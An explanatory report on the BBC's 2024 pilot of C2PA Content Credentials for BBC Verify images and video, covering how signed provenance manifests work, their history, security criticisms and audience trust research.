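# BBC Verify's use of C2PA Content Credentials on news images and video

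## How the BBC came to sign news images, 2019 to early 2024

BBC Verify is the team within BBC News that checks facts, images and video and explains its methods to audiences. In March 2024 the BBC began attaching signed provenance records, which describe where a piece of media came from and what has happened to it since, to some of the images and video the team had checked. The records, known publicly as Content Credentials, follow an open technical standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) showed that a BBC article carried one by 4 March 2024.

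BBC engineers had by then worked on the idea for about five years, and for most of that time BBC Verify did not exist. They developed the technology out of concern about forgers using the BBC's name, while the BBC created Verify out of concern about audiences who no longer took its word on trust. The pilot combined the two, though their purposes match less closely than they first appear to.

### BBC Verify and the case for showing the work

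The BBC announced BBC Verify on 17 May 2023. According to *BBC unveils Verify team of 60 journalists* (Maher, 2023), it would be a brand and a physical area of the London newsroom as well as a team of roughly 60 journalists, who came from existing BBC groups that did fact-checking, verification and open-source investigation. Open-source investigation draws on satellite images, phone recordings and advanced internet searches as well as interviews and public records. *BBC News effort tries to popularize new reporting methods, boost transparency* (Bauder, 2023) gives some early examples. When Russia claimed that a Ukrainian drone had tried to attack the Kremlin, the BBC gathered several videos of explosions in the night sky. It also used found footage to map what police had done during unrest at a housing complex.

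Much of this material is user-generated content, meaning images or video from members of the public. It often arrives without reliable information about when or where it was filmed. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes how BBC staff compare it with other sources, examine its metadata (the details of date, device or place that a file may carry), match the location and weather, and search for other copies online. Searching for other copies matters because a genuine clip can still mislead. *What is Media Provenance?*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, gives the example of a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in one country presented as proof of fraud in a current election elsewhere.

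The BBC was already doing this kind of checking before 2023, but Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, wanted audiences to see it. In remarks that Maher reported, she said the BBC did a lot of it, but audiences did not know because they never saw it. She explained her reasoning more fully to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 5 March 2024, according to the transcript, *The future of news* (2024). "If you know how it is made, you can trust what it says," she told the peers. She said the BBC had talked at length with audiences in Britain and abroad about what would make them trust it, and one answer was evidence.

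That claim about how people behave might be wrong. Alexa Koenig, who directs the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school, told Bauder that she agreed with the principle, but warned that showing methods can obscure as much as it reveals, because most people cannot read a satellite image. The Lords committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told Turness that not everybody saw BBC Verify as building trust, and pointed to a dispute that week over the team's eyewitness sources for a report on deaths around an aid convoy in Gaza. Turness defended the report and said early research showed that audiences welcomed the team.

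### What is inside a signed record

A C2PA record is a manifest, a signed package of statements about a media file. *Fighting Misinformation with Authenticated C2PA Provenance Metadata* (Earnshaw, Dupras and MacCormack, 2023) explains how software builds one.

A C2PA manifest starts with assertions, each of which is a single statement, such as a date, a place, a caption or an edit. One assertion holds a hash of the picture, a short code that software computes from the file and that changes if anything in the file changes. The software then computes a hash of every assertion and gathers those hashes into a list, which C2PA calls the claim. The signer signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate, a digital document from a recognised authority, ties that public key to a named person,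 organisation or tool. The finished manifest can be stored inside the image file or online at an address included in the file.

At the other end, software called a validator reads the manifest and checks it. The validator confirms that the signature matches the claim and that the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list, the certificates it accepts as belonging to known signers. It then computes a fresh hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest. Finally, it compares each assertion with its entry in the claim.

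For example, a reader might send the BBC a picture of a flooded high street. BBC Verify would establish where and when she took it, and the BBC would sign the file with the caption "Tewkesbury, 5 January".

If someone lightens one pixel, even too slightly to see, the validator's new hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the check fails. The failure doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change mattered. The check fails the same way whether a forger painted a body into the water or a website only compressed the picture to save space.

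Next, somebody leaves the picture alone and changes the caption in the manifest to "12 March". The picture's hash still matches, but the caption's hash no longer matches its entry in the claim. A careful forger would replace that entry too. That would change the claim, so the BBC's signature would no longer match it, and the forger would need the BBC's private key to make a new one. The forger could sign with a different key, and that signature would match the claim, but the certificate would name someone other than the BBC or come from an authority that the validator does not recognise.

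A forger has easier options, such as deleting the manifest, which leaves an ordinary photograph with no record. The forger can also post the untouched file on social media and type "12 March" above it. The file will pass every check, and only a reader who opens the record will find the BBC's date. Microsoft likewise said that an earlier system of its own did not stop people from changing images or their labels, but let viewers know that somebody had. The record would also pass if BBC Verify had got the date wrong. C2PA's design principles rule out any judgement on whether provenance data is good or bad. A validator establishes only that the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and have not changed since signing.

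When an editor crops a signed photograph or builds it into a graphic, the new manifest can enclose the old one as an "ingredient", so the chain of records may reach back to the camera. With a single hash of a whole streaming video, the viewer would have to download the entire file before the player could check any of it. The standard instead has software hash the video in chunks and combine those hashes, level by level, into one top hash, a structure called a Merkle tree. Only the top hash needs to go into the manifest. Each chunk arrives with the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the top hash, so the player can check the chunk immediately.

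### From Project Origin to C2PA

The BBC's part in this began in 2019. The same year, the director of a major news organisation watched several deepfakes with Microsoft's Eric Horvitz at the World Economic Forum in Davos and asked him what anyone could do. Horvitz, who told the story in a post for Microsoft (2021), went home and asked colleagues whether they could build a "glass-to-glass" system, one that keeps provenance with a picture from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. They designed AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance).

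The BBC and the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada already had their own provenance project, and the *New York Times* was studying how to attach context to news photographs as they circulate online. The groups met through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, notably at a meeting in London in May 2019, and joined forces as Project Origin. BBC engineers date Origin to 2019, while Horvitz wrote in 2021 that the partners had set it up "last year". The earlier date probably marks the start of the joint work, and the later one the formal partnership.

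In 2020, Aythora, Burke‐Agüero and colleagues set out the four partners' plan in *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*. They were worried above all about impostors. News now reached people through social media, away from the publisher's own site, and a forger could copy a trusted logo or, with deepfakes, a trusted studio and presenter. They considered two other defences and found both inadequate. Teaching audiences to be sceptical works, but it conflicts with decades of effort to make them trust news brands. Software that detects fakes may help only briefly, because forgers can train their own systems against it. The plan was instead to use provenance to mark genuine items.

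In Origin's design, the publisher would make a signed manifest and upload it to a central service, which would register it on a tamper-proof ledger. A browser or video player would then look the item up. The BBC had built a browser extension that compared the sound of a playing video with a stored fingerprint of the original. The partners said Origin would link an item to its publisher and reveal tampering on the way, but would not assess whether the item or the publisher was truthful.

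Origin's chain also started only at publication. Adobe was leading a separate effort, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which worked on the earlier steps, from the camera to the editor's desk. C2PA was formed to write one specification for both. The coalition announced its founding on 22 February 2021 (C2PA, 2021), which settles the year, although the BBC's own engineers have since given it as 2020, as Bevan and colleagues do. The founding members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, and CBC/Radio-Canada joined later. Project Origin and Adobe's initiative continued, promoting adoption in their own fields, while C2PA took over the technical work. It released a draft specification in September 2021, according to C2PA, and version 1.0 in January 2022.

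### The Kramatorsk video

Three months later, the BBC faced the kind of forgery that the Origin partners had described. On 8 April 2022, a missile struck the railway station at Kramatorsk in eastern Ukraine and killed at least 52 people; later counts put the number at 57. Within days, a fake video with the BBC's logo and watermark was circulating that blamed Ukraine. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the video claimed that the serial number of the Tochka-U missile matched those of missiles used by a Ukrainian unit. Putterman (2022) pointed out in *No evidence that Ukraine attacked a train station* that the serial number did not prove Ukraine was responsible and that Russia had recently used the same type of missile.

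The video spread through pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. HuffPost's *BBC Works To Remove Fake Video* (2022) reported that, according to the BBC, it also aired on Russian state television. Overeem wrote in *Video claiming ‘Ukraine responsible for train station attack’* that social media users shared it hundreds of thousands of times. On 13 April the BBC's press office tweeted that the video was fake and asked people to check stories on the BBC News website. 13News Now noted that Joe Inwood, the BBC producer covering the story, wrote much the same on Twitter.

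Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, later described the effect inside the corporation to the broadcasting trade outlet IBC. Everyone was horrified, she said, "but the only thing we could do was tweet denials". For some colleagues it was the moment "when they fully realised we needed to do more". (The same article credits a BBC Verify journalist with exposing the fake, which must be a later job title, since the team was still a year away.)

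Ellis was hardly a neutral witness. Her name had been on the Origin paper two years before, and it would be natural for her to remember the episode as a vindication. But she claims only that the video won over people who had not yet seen the point of the BBC's work on provenance, not that it started the work, which was then about three years old.

A signature would not have helped in April 2022. The forgers had no need to break one, because genuine BBC videos did not carry signatures and nobody expected them to. Earnshaw and colleagues accept this. They expect a missing record to look suspicious only after a period of wide adoption, as a company website without the browser's padlock does now. Until then, a signature can confirm that a video is genuine, but its absence cannot expose a fake.

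The BBC's practical work that year was small in scale. Earnshaw and Halford's slides of 10 November 2022, *Getting Ready for C2PA*, describe a basic command-line tool that wrote C2PA manifests. The engineers used it to test their understanding of the specification, check that signed files still played, and exchange files with Adobe, Truepic and Microsoft. Their next step was a friendlier demonstrator on which journalists could try signing and checking. By the spring of 2023 the BBC was still building a fuller version in its research laboratory and planning a study of how signing might fit its newsroom systems. The questions Earnshaw and colleagues listed for that stage included whether provenance data could make clearer to audiences how journalists choose and process their material.

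### Proof of origin and disclosure of checks

That question took the project beyond its original aim. Project Origin was meant to let viewers confirm, wherever they found a BBC item online, that the BBC had published it and that nobody had altered it since. Once BBC Verify existed, the engineers could also sign an account of how journalists had checked a picture that came from a stranger. Bevan and colleagues present the pilot as serving both purposes, because audiences could judge an item in the light of the BBC's checks and anyone who found the file elsewhere could trace it back to the BBC.

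Cryptography matters much more for proving origin than for disclosing checks. Proof of origin depends on it almost entirely, because a signature, unlike a logo, is hard to copy. But the signature helps only if the record stays intact across other companies' platforms and the viewer has a validator. On its own website, the BBC could explain in a plain text box how BBC Verify had placed the flooded high street in Tewkesbury, and most readers would never miss the signature. The signature also can't show that the checks were sound, only that the BBC stands behind them, so its value there depends on the reader's opinion of the BBC. Whether such a box changes that opinion is a question for audience research, and the BBC had been asking the public versions of that question since 2021.

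## What the March 2024 pilot put on the page and in the file

On 4 March 2024, a button labelled "how we verified this" appeared beneath some images and videos on the BBC News website. Clicking it opened a panel that listed the checks BBC Verify had made and a few publication details. The BBC used the button only on BBC Verify's material, in a few stories. In *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, Marcus (2024), an executive product manager at BBC News Labs, which tests new tools and formats for BBC journalism, called it "a limited trial".

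Turness was more confident than Marcus. She said in the same announcement that the new feature would let consumers see "how we have checked and verified that the images we use are authentic". Taken literally, that covers every image the BBC publishes, but the pilot covered only a handful. She also said, as if it were settled, that audiences who learn how the BBC knows something feel they can trust its journalism even more. Marcus still saw it as an open question whether audiences would find the information valuable, and the trial was meant to gather data on that.

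### A video from Haiti

One of the first stories with the new panel was about a jailbreak in Haiti. Armed gangs had stormed the country's two largest prisons the previous weekend and reportedly freed about 4,000 inmates, according to DW's *Haiti's capital descends into chaos as gangs take control*. The gangs were demanding the prime minister's resignation. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* uses the BBC's report on the jailbreak as its BBC example.

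The BBC's coverage included a video of a gunfight in a cemetery. According to PetaPixel, the panel contained an explanation of how the editorial team had worked out where the video was filmed, and a note that it had not appeared online before.

Geolocation would catch a gunfight filmed in another country, but not an old video of the same cemetery. The search for earlier copies can catch old footage, but less reliably, because it can miss a copy and a person can keep a clip for years before posting it. Neither check establishes who was shooting at whom. Readers can work out these limits only if the BBC names the checks, which a plain "verified" label would not have done.

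### From the newsroom tool to the article

Bevan and colleagues describe the system behind the panel in their 2024 paper. BBC Verify staff use an internal tool to collect user-generated content, record what they find out about it and approve it for use. The engineers wrote a plugin for that tool instead of a separate program because they wanted signing to add almost no work for journalists. This was realistic, since the journalists already had to make the checks before the BBC could publish.

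The plugin turned the journalists' notes into C2PA assertions. The engineers formatted these using ClaimReview, which has fields for the claim under review, the organisation reviewing it and the verdict. ClaimReview comes from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that website owners use to label information so that other companies' software can read it. Fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, and search engines and social media platforms often rely on those tags when they label misleading posts, as *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021) explains.

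For the cemetery video, the claim might be that the footage shows a gunfight at a particular place in Haiti, with the BBC as reviewer. This is a slightly odd use of ClaimReview, because fact-checkers mostly apply it to other people's false statements, while the BBC was confirming something it was about to publish itself. The engineers mapped as much of their own data as the format allowed and left some of its fields unused. C2PA lets signers add assertions in outside formats, so the standard did not have to change.

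The BBC then signed the file with a certificate from Truepic, a founding member of C2PA. Truepic was the first certificate authority for a list of news publishers that the IPTC was setting up. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were the trial participants. Truepic's certificates were accepted by the public validator on the Content Credentials website and by Origin Verify, a public validator that the IPTC launched with the BBC's help. According to the IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool*, Origin Verify checks each signature against the publisher list.

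Finally, a journalist inserted a component into the article, much as they would insert a photograph. The component displayed the video and the record together in an expandable layout that drew on the BBC's research with audiences. A link opened the same file on the Content Credentials website, where the validator read and checked the manifest.

### Why the BBC started with material from strangers

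The BBC began with user-generated content, even though this was the material whose origins it knew least about. One reason was that its own research suggested people trusted such images more than professional ones. The more practical reason was that the BBC had to check this material by hand before using it, so each item already came with a written account of where and when journalists believed it was filmed.

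Bevan and colleagues call that account a proxy for the data that cameras might supply in future. Leica and Sony had begun to sell cameras that sign a photograph as they take it, but someone filming a gunfight on a phone in Haiti was very unlikely to own one. The BBC therefore signed its journalists' conclusions in place of the data a device would have recorded. If a signed photograph arrived from such a camera, the system could add the BBC's assertions to the existing record.

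A proxy of this kind is a different sort of evidence from the time and position that a camera records during filming. A journalist works backwards from the picture, perhaps by matching a wall or a row of tombs to a satellite image, and may get it wrong. But the journalist's method does not depend on the honesty of whoever held the camera or on the security of the device.

The BBC's signature could also protect the person filming, because the certificate names the BBC and the record need not name the source. In a set of answers for publishers, the IPTC (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz, who says anonymity conflicts with proof of origin because nobody can show where truly anonymous material came from. He suggests that the creator prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the material publicly. If the BBC did this, the public would have to trust it about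 everything that happened before it received the file.

### The shortcuts, and a contradiction

The BBC kept the pilot small partly by leaving things out. IPTC's *How can a media organisation implement Media Provenance and C2PA?* describes what it skipped. One passage calls the BBC's files "our media", so somebody at the BBC probably wrote it.

News websites normally make several copies of each picture, for phones, tablets and large screens. Every resized copy has a different hash, so it needs a new signature, and the software that makes the copies is often outside the newsroom's own systems. The BBC avoided the problem by serving the signed files directly, without resizing them or converting them to another format. CBC/Radio-Canada, for the same reason, added an instruction to the web addresses of its signed images that stopped its delivery system from altering them. The BBC's approach was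 practical because only a few stories were involved, and it would be harder to use across the whole site.

The BBC also stored a copy of the record next to the picture or video as JSON, a plain text format that software can easily read. Code on the website filled in the panel from this copy, so readers' browsers did not open the signed file to get the text.

The audience's browsers did not check the signature either. According to the IPTC, the BBC left out a validator because it saw no need to check the file again on its own website. Bevan and colleagues give a different impression, writing that any change to the file or its metadata would show up "both on the Content Credentials website and on our own platform", where the audience could see it.

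These accounts are hard to reconcile. If someone with access to the BBC's servers had replaced the cemetery video with footage from another country, the JSON file would not have changed, and the panel beneath the wrong video would still have described a cemetery in Haiti. Readers who followed the link to the Content Credentials website would have found either a failed check or no record at all, but those who stayed on the BBC's page would have noticed nothing unless the BBC ran a further check that neither account describes. The engineers may have added such a check after the initial trial, or the paper may describe the design they were aiming for. For the first weeks of the pilot, the IPTC's version is more believable because it gives both the mechanism and the reason for it.

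The omission made little difference to security on the BBC's own site. Anyone able to swap a video there could probably also rewrite the panel or disable a validator supplied by the BBC's page, and browsers already use similar cryptography to confirm that a page comes from the BBC. But readers who only opened the panel got no benefit from the signature.

### A valid signature and a true picture

A reader who did follow the link could confirm that the BBC had made these statements about this file and that nobody had altered the statements or the file since. The reader could not use it to confirm that BBC Verify had correctly identified the cemetery's location.

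The BBC also signed a video only when it published it, so the signed history left out anything that had happened to the video before then unless a journalist found it and wrote it down. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the general point that cryptographic checks cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, or show that the scene itself is true. If the person who filmed the gunfight had cut the first ten seconds of the video, the file would still have passed every cryptographic check.

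The certificate did not guarantee accuracy either. When the IPTC (2024) launched its list of verified publishers, it said that it checked only that publishers were who they claimed to be. It would revoke a certificate if the private key was compromised, but never for editorial reasons. The rule is sensible, since few newsrooms would want a standards body ruling on their journalism. But it also means that if BBC Verify gave the wrong location for a video, then corrected the article and signed a new version, any copy a reader had already saved would keep the mistaken record and a valid signature.

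From the beginning, people confused the credentials with the verification work they recorded. PetaPixel reported that the BBC had verified the Haiti video "using the Content Credentials tool", but journalists had verified it and the tool had recorded their work. The BBC's publicity added to the confusion. Turness spoke of images being authentic, and Marcus wrote that the credentials could help audiences tell trustworthy media from fakes.

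The engineers were more careful. Bevan and colleagues say that audiences can decide whether an item is trustworthy "based on how much they trust the BBC". This caveat is awkward for a feature meant to increase trust, because the feature seems to help only people who already have some trust in the BBC. The description of the checks partly addresses this problem, since a sceptical reader with a map could try to find the cemetery without taking the BBC's word for it, though few would bother.

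### The April 2026 security critique

The BBC's caveat assumes that the signature at least serves its narrower purpose. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues disputed that too in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. The researchers, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one from the US National Security Agency (NSA), called their work the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They advised against relying on the system yet for high-stakes uses, including journalism.

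The group found only two security promises in the C2PA specifications. The first is that validators can detect tampering with the record, and the second is that they can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The second promise doesn't cover the whole file because the signer may exclude some parts from the hash. The group judged that C2PA met neither promise.

The most serious problem for a broadcaster is a stolen or misused key. When a key is no longer safe, the authority revokes its certificate, but C2PA does not require validators to check for this. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. If a thief took the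 BBC's key, the IPTC could revoke its certificate, but fakes signed in the BBC's name might still pass validation.

Timestamps were another weakness. A signer can have an outside service certify the time of signing, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach a different one. Golaszewski and colleagues did so, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. The attack could mislead people about when the BBC had signed a file, which matters in a dispute over what the BBC knew and when. It would not change a date that the BBC had written into an assertion, such as the day someone filmed a flood.

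Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the GPS position outside the part of the file that the signature protects, partly so that people could remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the position in a signed photograph, and a validator showed the false location. In the BBC's pilot, journalists' manual checks stood in for camera data. Their findings were less exposed to this kind of tampering because the plugin put them into assertions, which the signature covers.

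Signed files can also stop validating even if nobody has changed them. An image from a pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. In a news example from the IPTC, one of CBC/Radio-Canada's sample images no longer validates because it carries an older certificate.

The IPTC's set of answers from July 2026 is the closest thing to a reply from the news industry, though it does not mention the study. One answer addresses whether anyone can hack C2PA metadata. In it, the IPTC says that the system uses the same public-key cryptography as internet banking, that recent versions have fixed problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that a conformance programme vets products. It adds that the US standards agency NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries have reviewed the technology.

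Most of this does not address the criticism from Golaszewski and colleagues, who agree that the cryptography is sound but object to the way C2PA uses it. Requiring a timestamp does not stop someone from replacing it. They also found that the conformance programme relied largely on self-reporting by companies, with no inspection of source code. The guidance from the NSA (2025) and its partner agencies came out more than a year before the study. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the group's suggestions in January 2026, but the group says version 2.4, released that April, addressed none of its remaining concerns.

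A better, narrower defence of the BBC is that none of these attacks lets a stranger produce a BBC signature without the BBC's private key, or alter a signed picture and its caption while keeping the signature valid. Golaszewski and colleagues based their full analysis on version 2.2 of the specification, and the BBC's 2024 paper cites version 2.0, so they did not test the pilot itself. They also call C2PA a promising idea and think signals about a file's history can be a useful partial step.

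The critique hardly matters on the BBC's own pages, where readers were relying on the BBC and no validator was running, but it matters a good deal for the pilot's other purpose, which was to let people trace a file back to the BBC after it had been shared elsewhere. A validator that ignores revocation could then attribute a forgery to the BBC, making it more convincing than the Kramatorsk video, which had only a logo.

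## What audience research found about trust, 2021 to 2026

The BBC's designers began studying how people respond to provenance information in 2021, about two years before BBC Verify existed. Two of the researchers later described the work at a Market Research Society conference. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, the team started with open-ended research on 12 to 15 people, then surveyed 200. It worked out with participants what a provenance panel should contain, tried prototypes on them, and then tested whether the provenance information changed how much people trusted a picture.

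### What people wanted to know about a picture

Bevan and colleagues report results from the early work, which combined 15 one-to-one interviews with the survey of 200. People wanted a description of the image, its date, time and place, and the names of its photographer, owner and publisher. They also wanted to know whether anyone had edited it, whether AI was involved, and whether and how anyone had verified it.

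In the survey, 76% of respondents preferred a medium amount of information, which seems to conflict with the 52% who wanted additional information about the image. The designers reconciled the two by displaying the essentials and keeping the rest available. 89% of respondents agreed that the information was useful. With 200 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of up to seven points for such figures. The BBC also reported that under-35s cared more about who had made, published and owned a picture, while over-35s cared more about facts such as its date and time, but this age difference is even less certain.

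Wording mattered too. Most people wanted to be told plainly whether anyone had edited the image, but some cared only about edits that could change its meaning. Participants did not accept generative AI in news, except in reports about AI itself, and wanted a clear warning when it was used.

People also wanted an independent body to do the verifying. The pilot could not offer this, because its outside parties confirmed only the BBC's identity. The request suggests that some people's doubts were about who did the checking, which a fuller account of the BBC's methods would not address. However, it would be impractical for a newsroom to send every phone video to an outside examiner before publishing it.

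### Drop-downs and traffic lights

C2PA recommends up to four levels of disclosure, from a mark showing that a record exists to full technical detail. The BBC concentrated on the mark and a short summary. People in the design research wanted to see the text and picture together without leaving the page or having the picture covered. They expected a pop-up but preferred a drop-down. The designers tried several layouts within the limits of the website and app, and *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) calls the drop-down "the most effective and desired format".

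Monday and Strappelli accept that people may want a traffic-light system to flag misleading content. The BBC decided against one because it can lead people to misread the facts. A green light on the video of the cemetery gunfight in Haiti, for example, could only mean that the BBC's record was intact, but many readers would take it to mean that the gunfight happened as described.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) saw participants mistake a problem with a picture's provenance record for a problem with the picture itself. Ritchie worked for the BBC, and two of the other researchers worked for Adobe. Their experiment used an icon that changed colour when something was wrong with the record. One participant liked the way the colour "indicated there could be a problem with the image", and others asked for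 a red, amber and green system.

Forstner, Lysova and colleagues compared a C2PA label with a letter grade based on the Nutri-Score panels on food packets in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*. Their 202 participants in the UK and the US found the grade clearer and more appealing, especially in colour. But across all the labels, 44% of participants thought the label rated the article, though it applied only to the picture. The BBC gave up some clarity when it rejected traffic-light labels to avoid giving a verdict it could not support.

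### A mostly neutral effect on trust

The BBC's trust tests used editorial photographs, stock images and user-generated content. The researchers measured trust with questions the BBC already used internally. Monday and Strappelli describe the effect of adding provenance as "primarily neutral", with some signs of an increase. However, trust in BBC News content rose among people who do not use the BBC. BBC R&D's *Increasing trust in content* (2023) mentioned this gain before the pilot began.

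These findings are hard to reconcile, because Monday and Strappelli also say that the neutral result held for non-users. Aleksandra Gojkovic, a senior researcher on the project, gave a simpler account at the conference. She said provenance had "significantly increased trust among non-BBC users" and made no difference to BBC users, who already trusted it highly. The result for BBC users fits poorly with Turness's claim, made when the pilot was announced, that audiences who learn how the BBC knows something trust it more.

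The gain is hard to assess because the BBC did not publish how many people took part in the trust tests, how many were non-users, what scores they gave or how large the increase was. The figure of 200 comes from the design survey. "Significantly" may be a statistical term or only emphasis. The neutral result is also hard to interpret without the sample size, because a small test can easily miss a modest effect.

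The tests also found what the BBC calls an "equaliser". Without provenance, people trusted user-generated images most, then stock images, then editorial ones, but they trusted all three equally when provenance was shown. Gojkovic's account suggests that trust in editorial images rose to match the others. If so, either the rise was small or trust in some of the other images fell, because average trust hardly changed. Nobody outside the BBC can tell which without the scores.

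The pilot's choice of user-generated content therefore seems odd as a way to raise trust, since audiences already trusted that material most. It makes more sense as a way to help people judge which material deserves their trust. A newsroom usually knows far more about the origin of its own photographer's picture than about a stranger's phone video, so people who trust the video more are misjudging the two. If provenance information corrected this, trust could rise for the picture and fall for the video, leaving the average unchanged even though people's judgment had improved.

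The BBC also varied the amount of information, and a high level of detail brought no more trust than a medium level, according to Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025). Media Cluster Norway is an industry group that manages Project Reynir, an effort to bring C2PA into Norwegian newsrooms.

### The live trial's 83%

The public pilot's results were much more favourable. Monday and Strappelli report that 1,200 people answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Of these, 83% said they trusted the media more after seeing the Content Credentials, 96% found the credentials useful and 96% found them informative.

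The 1,200 respondents were self-selected. They had to notice the feature and choose to answer, and readers who found the panel dull had little reason to do so. The BBC did not report how many readers saw the panel but did not respond.

The live trial also measured trust differently. In the trust tests, researchers could compare ratings of pictures with and without provenance. The live trial had no such comparison and relied on readers to report whether their own trust had changed. Readers who had just seen an explanation of how journalists located a cemetery could guess which answer the BBC hoped for. The percentage also counts a reader whose trust rose very slightly the same as one who changed their opinion of the BBC completely, so a large majority can report more trust even if the average barely rises.

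The two studies also showed people different material. Readers in the live trial saw BBC Verify's account of its checks, which may matter more to them than a date and a photographer's name. Neither study separated the effects of these two kinds of information.

The controlled tests deserve more weight on whether provenance raises trust, even without published scores. The live trial is better evidence that people who engage with such a panel like it. Monday and Strappelli called the trial limited and said more live trials would help the BBC reach a representative understanding. The University of Bergen researchers who ran the next major experiment were less careful, citing the BBC's figure as showing that the labels increase trust among 83% of participants.

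### The Bergen experiment

That experiment has a much larger sample and published effect sizes. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested 6,114 adults in October and November 2024: 2,053 in the US, 2,044 in the UK and 2,017 in Norway. The polling company YouGov supplied the participants. The researchers modelled the procedure on the BBC's and presented the paper at ICWSM 2026, an academic conference on social media.

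Each person saw six mock-ups of news articles on a phone screen, each with a headline, a picture and an opening paragraph. Three came from an outlet with high public trust in that person's country and three from an outlet with low trust. British participants saw BBC News, which 62% of people trusted in a Reuters Institute survey, and The Sun, which 15% trusted. Norwegians saw NRK and ABC Nyheter, and Americans saw CBS News and HuffPost.

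The researchers randomly assigned each set of three articles one of four levels of detail. Some sets had no label, and some had only the Content Credentials logo. Others had the logo and a description of the picture, its source, date and place. The fullest version also explained how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits it had made. After each set, people rated the outlet and its images on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rise, in points, compared with no label.

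| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Transparency of its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Source details | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| Full details | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.01 |

Transparency ratings were almost bound to rise, because the questions were about whether it was clear who had made the picture and when, and the label included that information. Trust in the outlet is a harder test, and it rose modestly with full details, from about 3.9 to 4.4. The labels explained only about 2% of the variation between a person's ratings of the two outlets.

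Trattner and colleagues chart the UK results for BBC News and The Sun without printing the numbers. They report that full details produced the highest trust in all three countries, and that the logo alone did not increase trust in the US.

Outlets with low trust gained slightly more from the labels. They started about a point behind the trusted outlets, and each extra level of detail raised their trust by 0.05 of a point more. Over three levels that closes roughly 15% of the gap, so an outlet like The Sun would still be trusted less than BBC News.

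The Bergen results differ from the BBC's but don't flatly contradict them. The BBC found a mostly neutral effect on trust, but its tests could have missed a gain of a few tenths of a point if they were about as small as its design survey. The BBC also found no benefit beyond a medium amount of detail, while in Bergen the fullest label did best. That label explained how the outlet had verified the picture, so people may have responded to the kind of information rather than the amount.

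In the Bergen study, Trattner and colleagues compared an outlet's existing users with non-users on the credibility and transparency of images, not on trust in the outlet. Credibility rose in both groups, and existing users gained about 0.04 of a point more per level. Media Cluster Norway therefore overstates the finding when it reports that trust rose most among existing users, the opposite of the BBC's result. Trattner and colleagues also found no detectable difference by age, sex, politics or general trust in the media in the effect on trust in the outlet. This is encouraging for the BBC because it suggests that labels also work on people who are not already inclined to believe the news.

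However, the set-up favoured the labels. They were shown open beneath the picture in a short preview, and participants received points for completing the survey. The researchers chose articles mostly about finance and economics to avoid strong political reactions. All the pictures were stock or editorial images, so nobody saw a stranger's phone video of the kind BBC Verify signed.

The BBC's page put the details behind a button, so a reader who did not press it saw something closer to the logo-only version, which had a gain of 0.13. Many readers may not notice even that. Project Reynir and the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested a provenance icon on 2,032 people, and 60% did not notice it, according to Media Cluster Norway. In the experiment by Forstner and colleagues, 2% to 6% of people clicked for an explanation of the label.

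The Bergen experiment has also appeared under other names, which can make it look like several studies. Project Reynir commissioned it, and the project's leader, Marianne Fjellhaug, presented it at a summit in Toronto in April 2026. IPTC describes it as a study by the universities of Bergen and Amsterdam with over 6,000 respondents across the three countries. Media Cluster Norway's *Project Reynir Shapes the Global Conversation on Media Provenance* (2026) credits it to MediaFutures, the Bergen research centre where Trattner works. Kaptur (2026), a trade site, gave the sample as roughly 2,000 across three countries, probably because it mistook the number per country for the total or mixed in the TV 2 test. Research Live's remark that others had repeated the BBC's project in Norway and the US probably refers to the Bergen work too.

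### Trusting more and trusting the right things

The Bergen experiment used pictures from real news articles, so the researchers could treat any rise in trust as a good result. But they invented some of the label text, supplying details that outlets had not published and using the same placeholder text for edits throughout. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their trust rose. A forger who put a plausible date and place under a fake might gain similar trust, unless readers checked who had signed it.

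Feng and colleagues tested whether labels help people tell which pictures are deceptive. They showed 595 people in the US and the UK nine posts, some of them misleading, in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. About half the participants saw feeds in which every provenance record appeared normal. The others saw a mixture of normal, incomplete and invalid records, where "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately did not explain these terms, because platforms often introduce labels without explanation.

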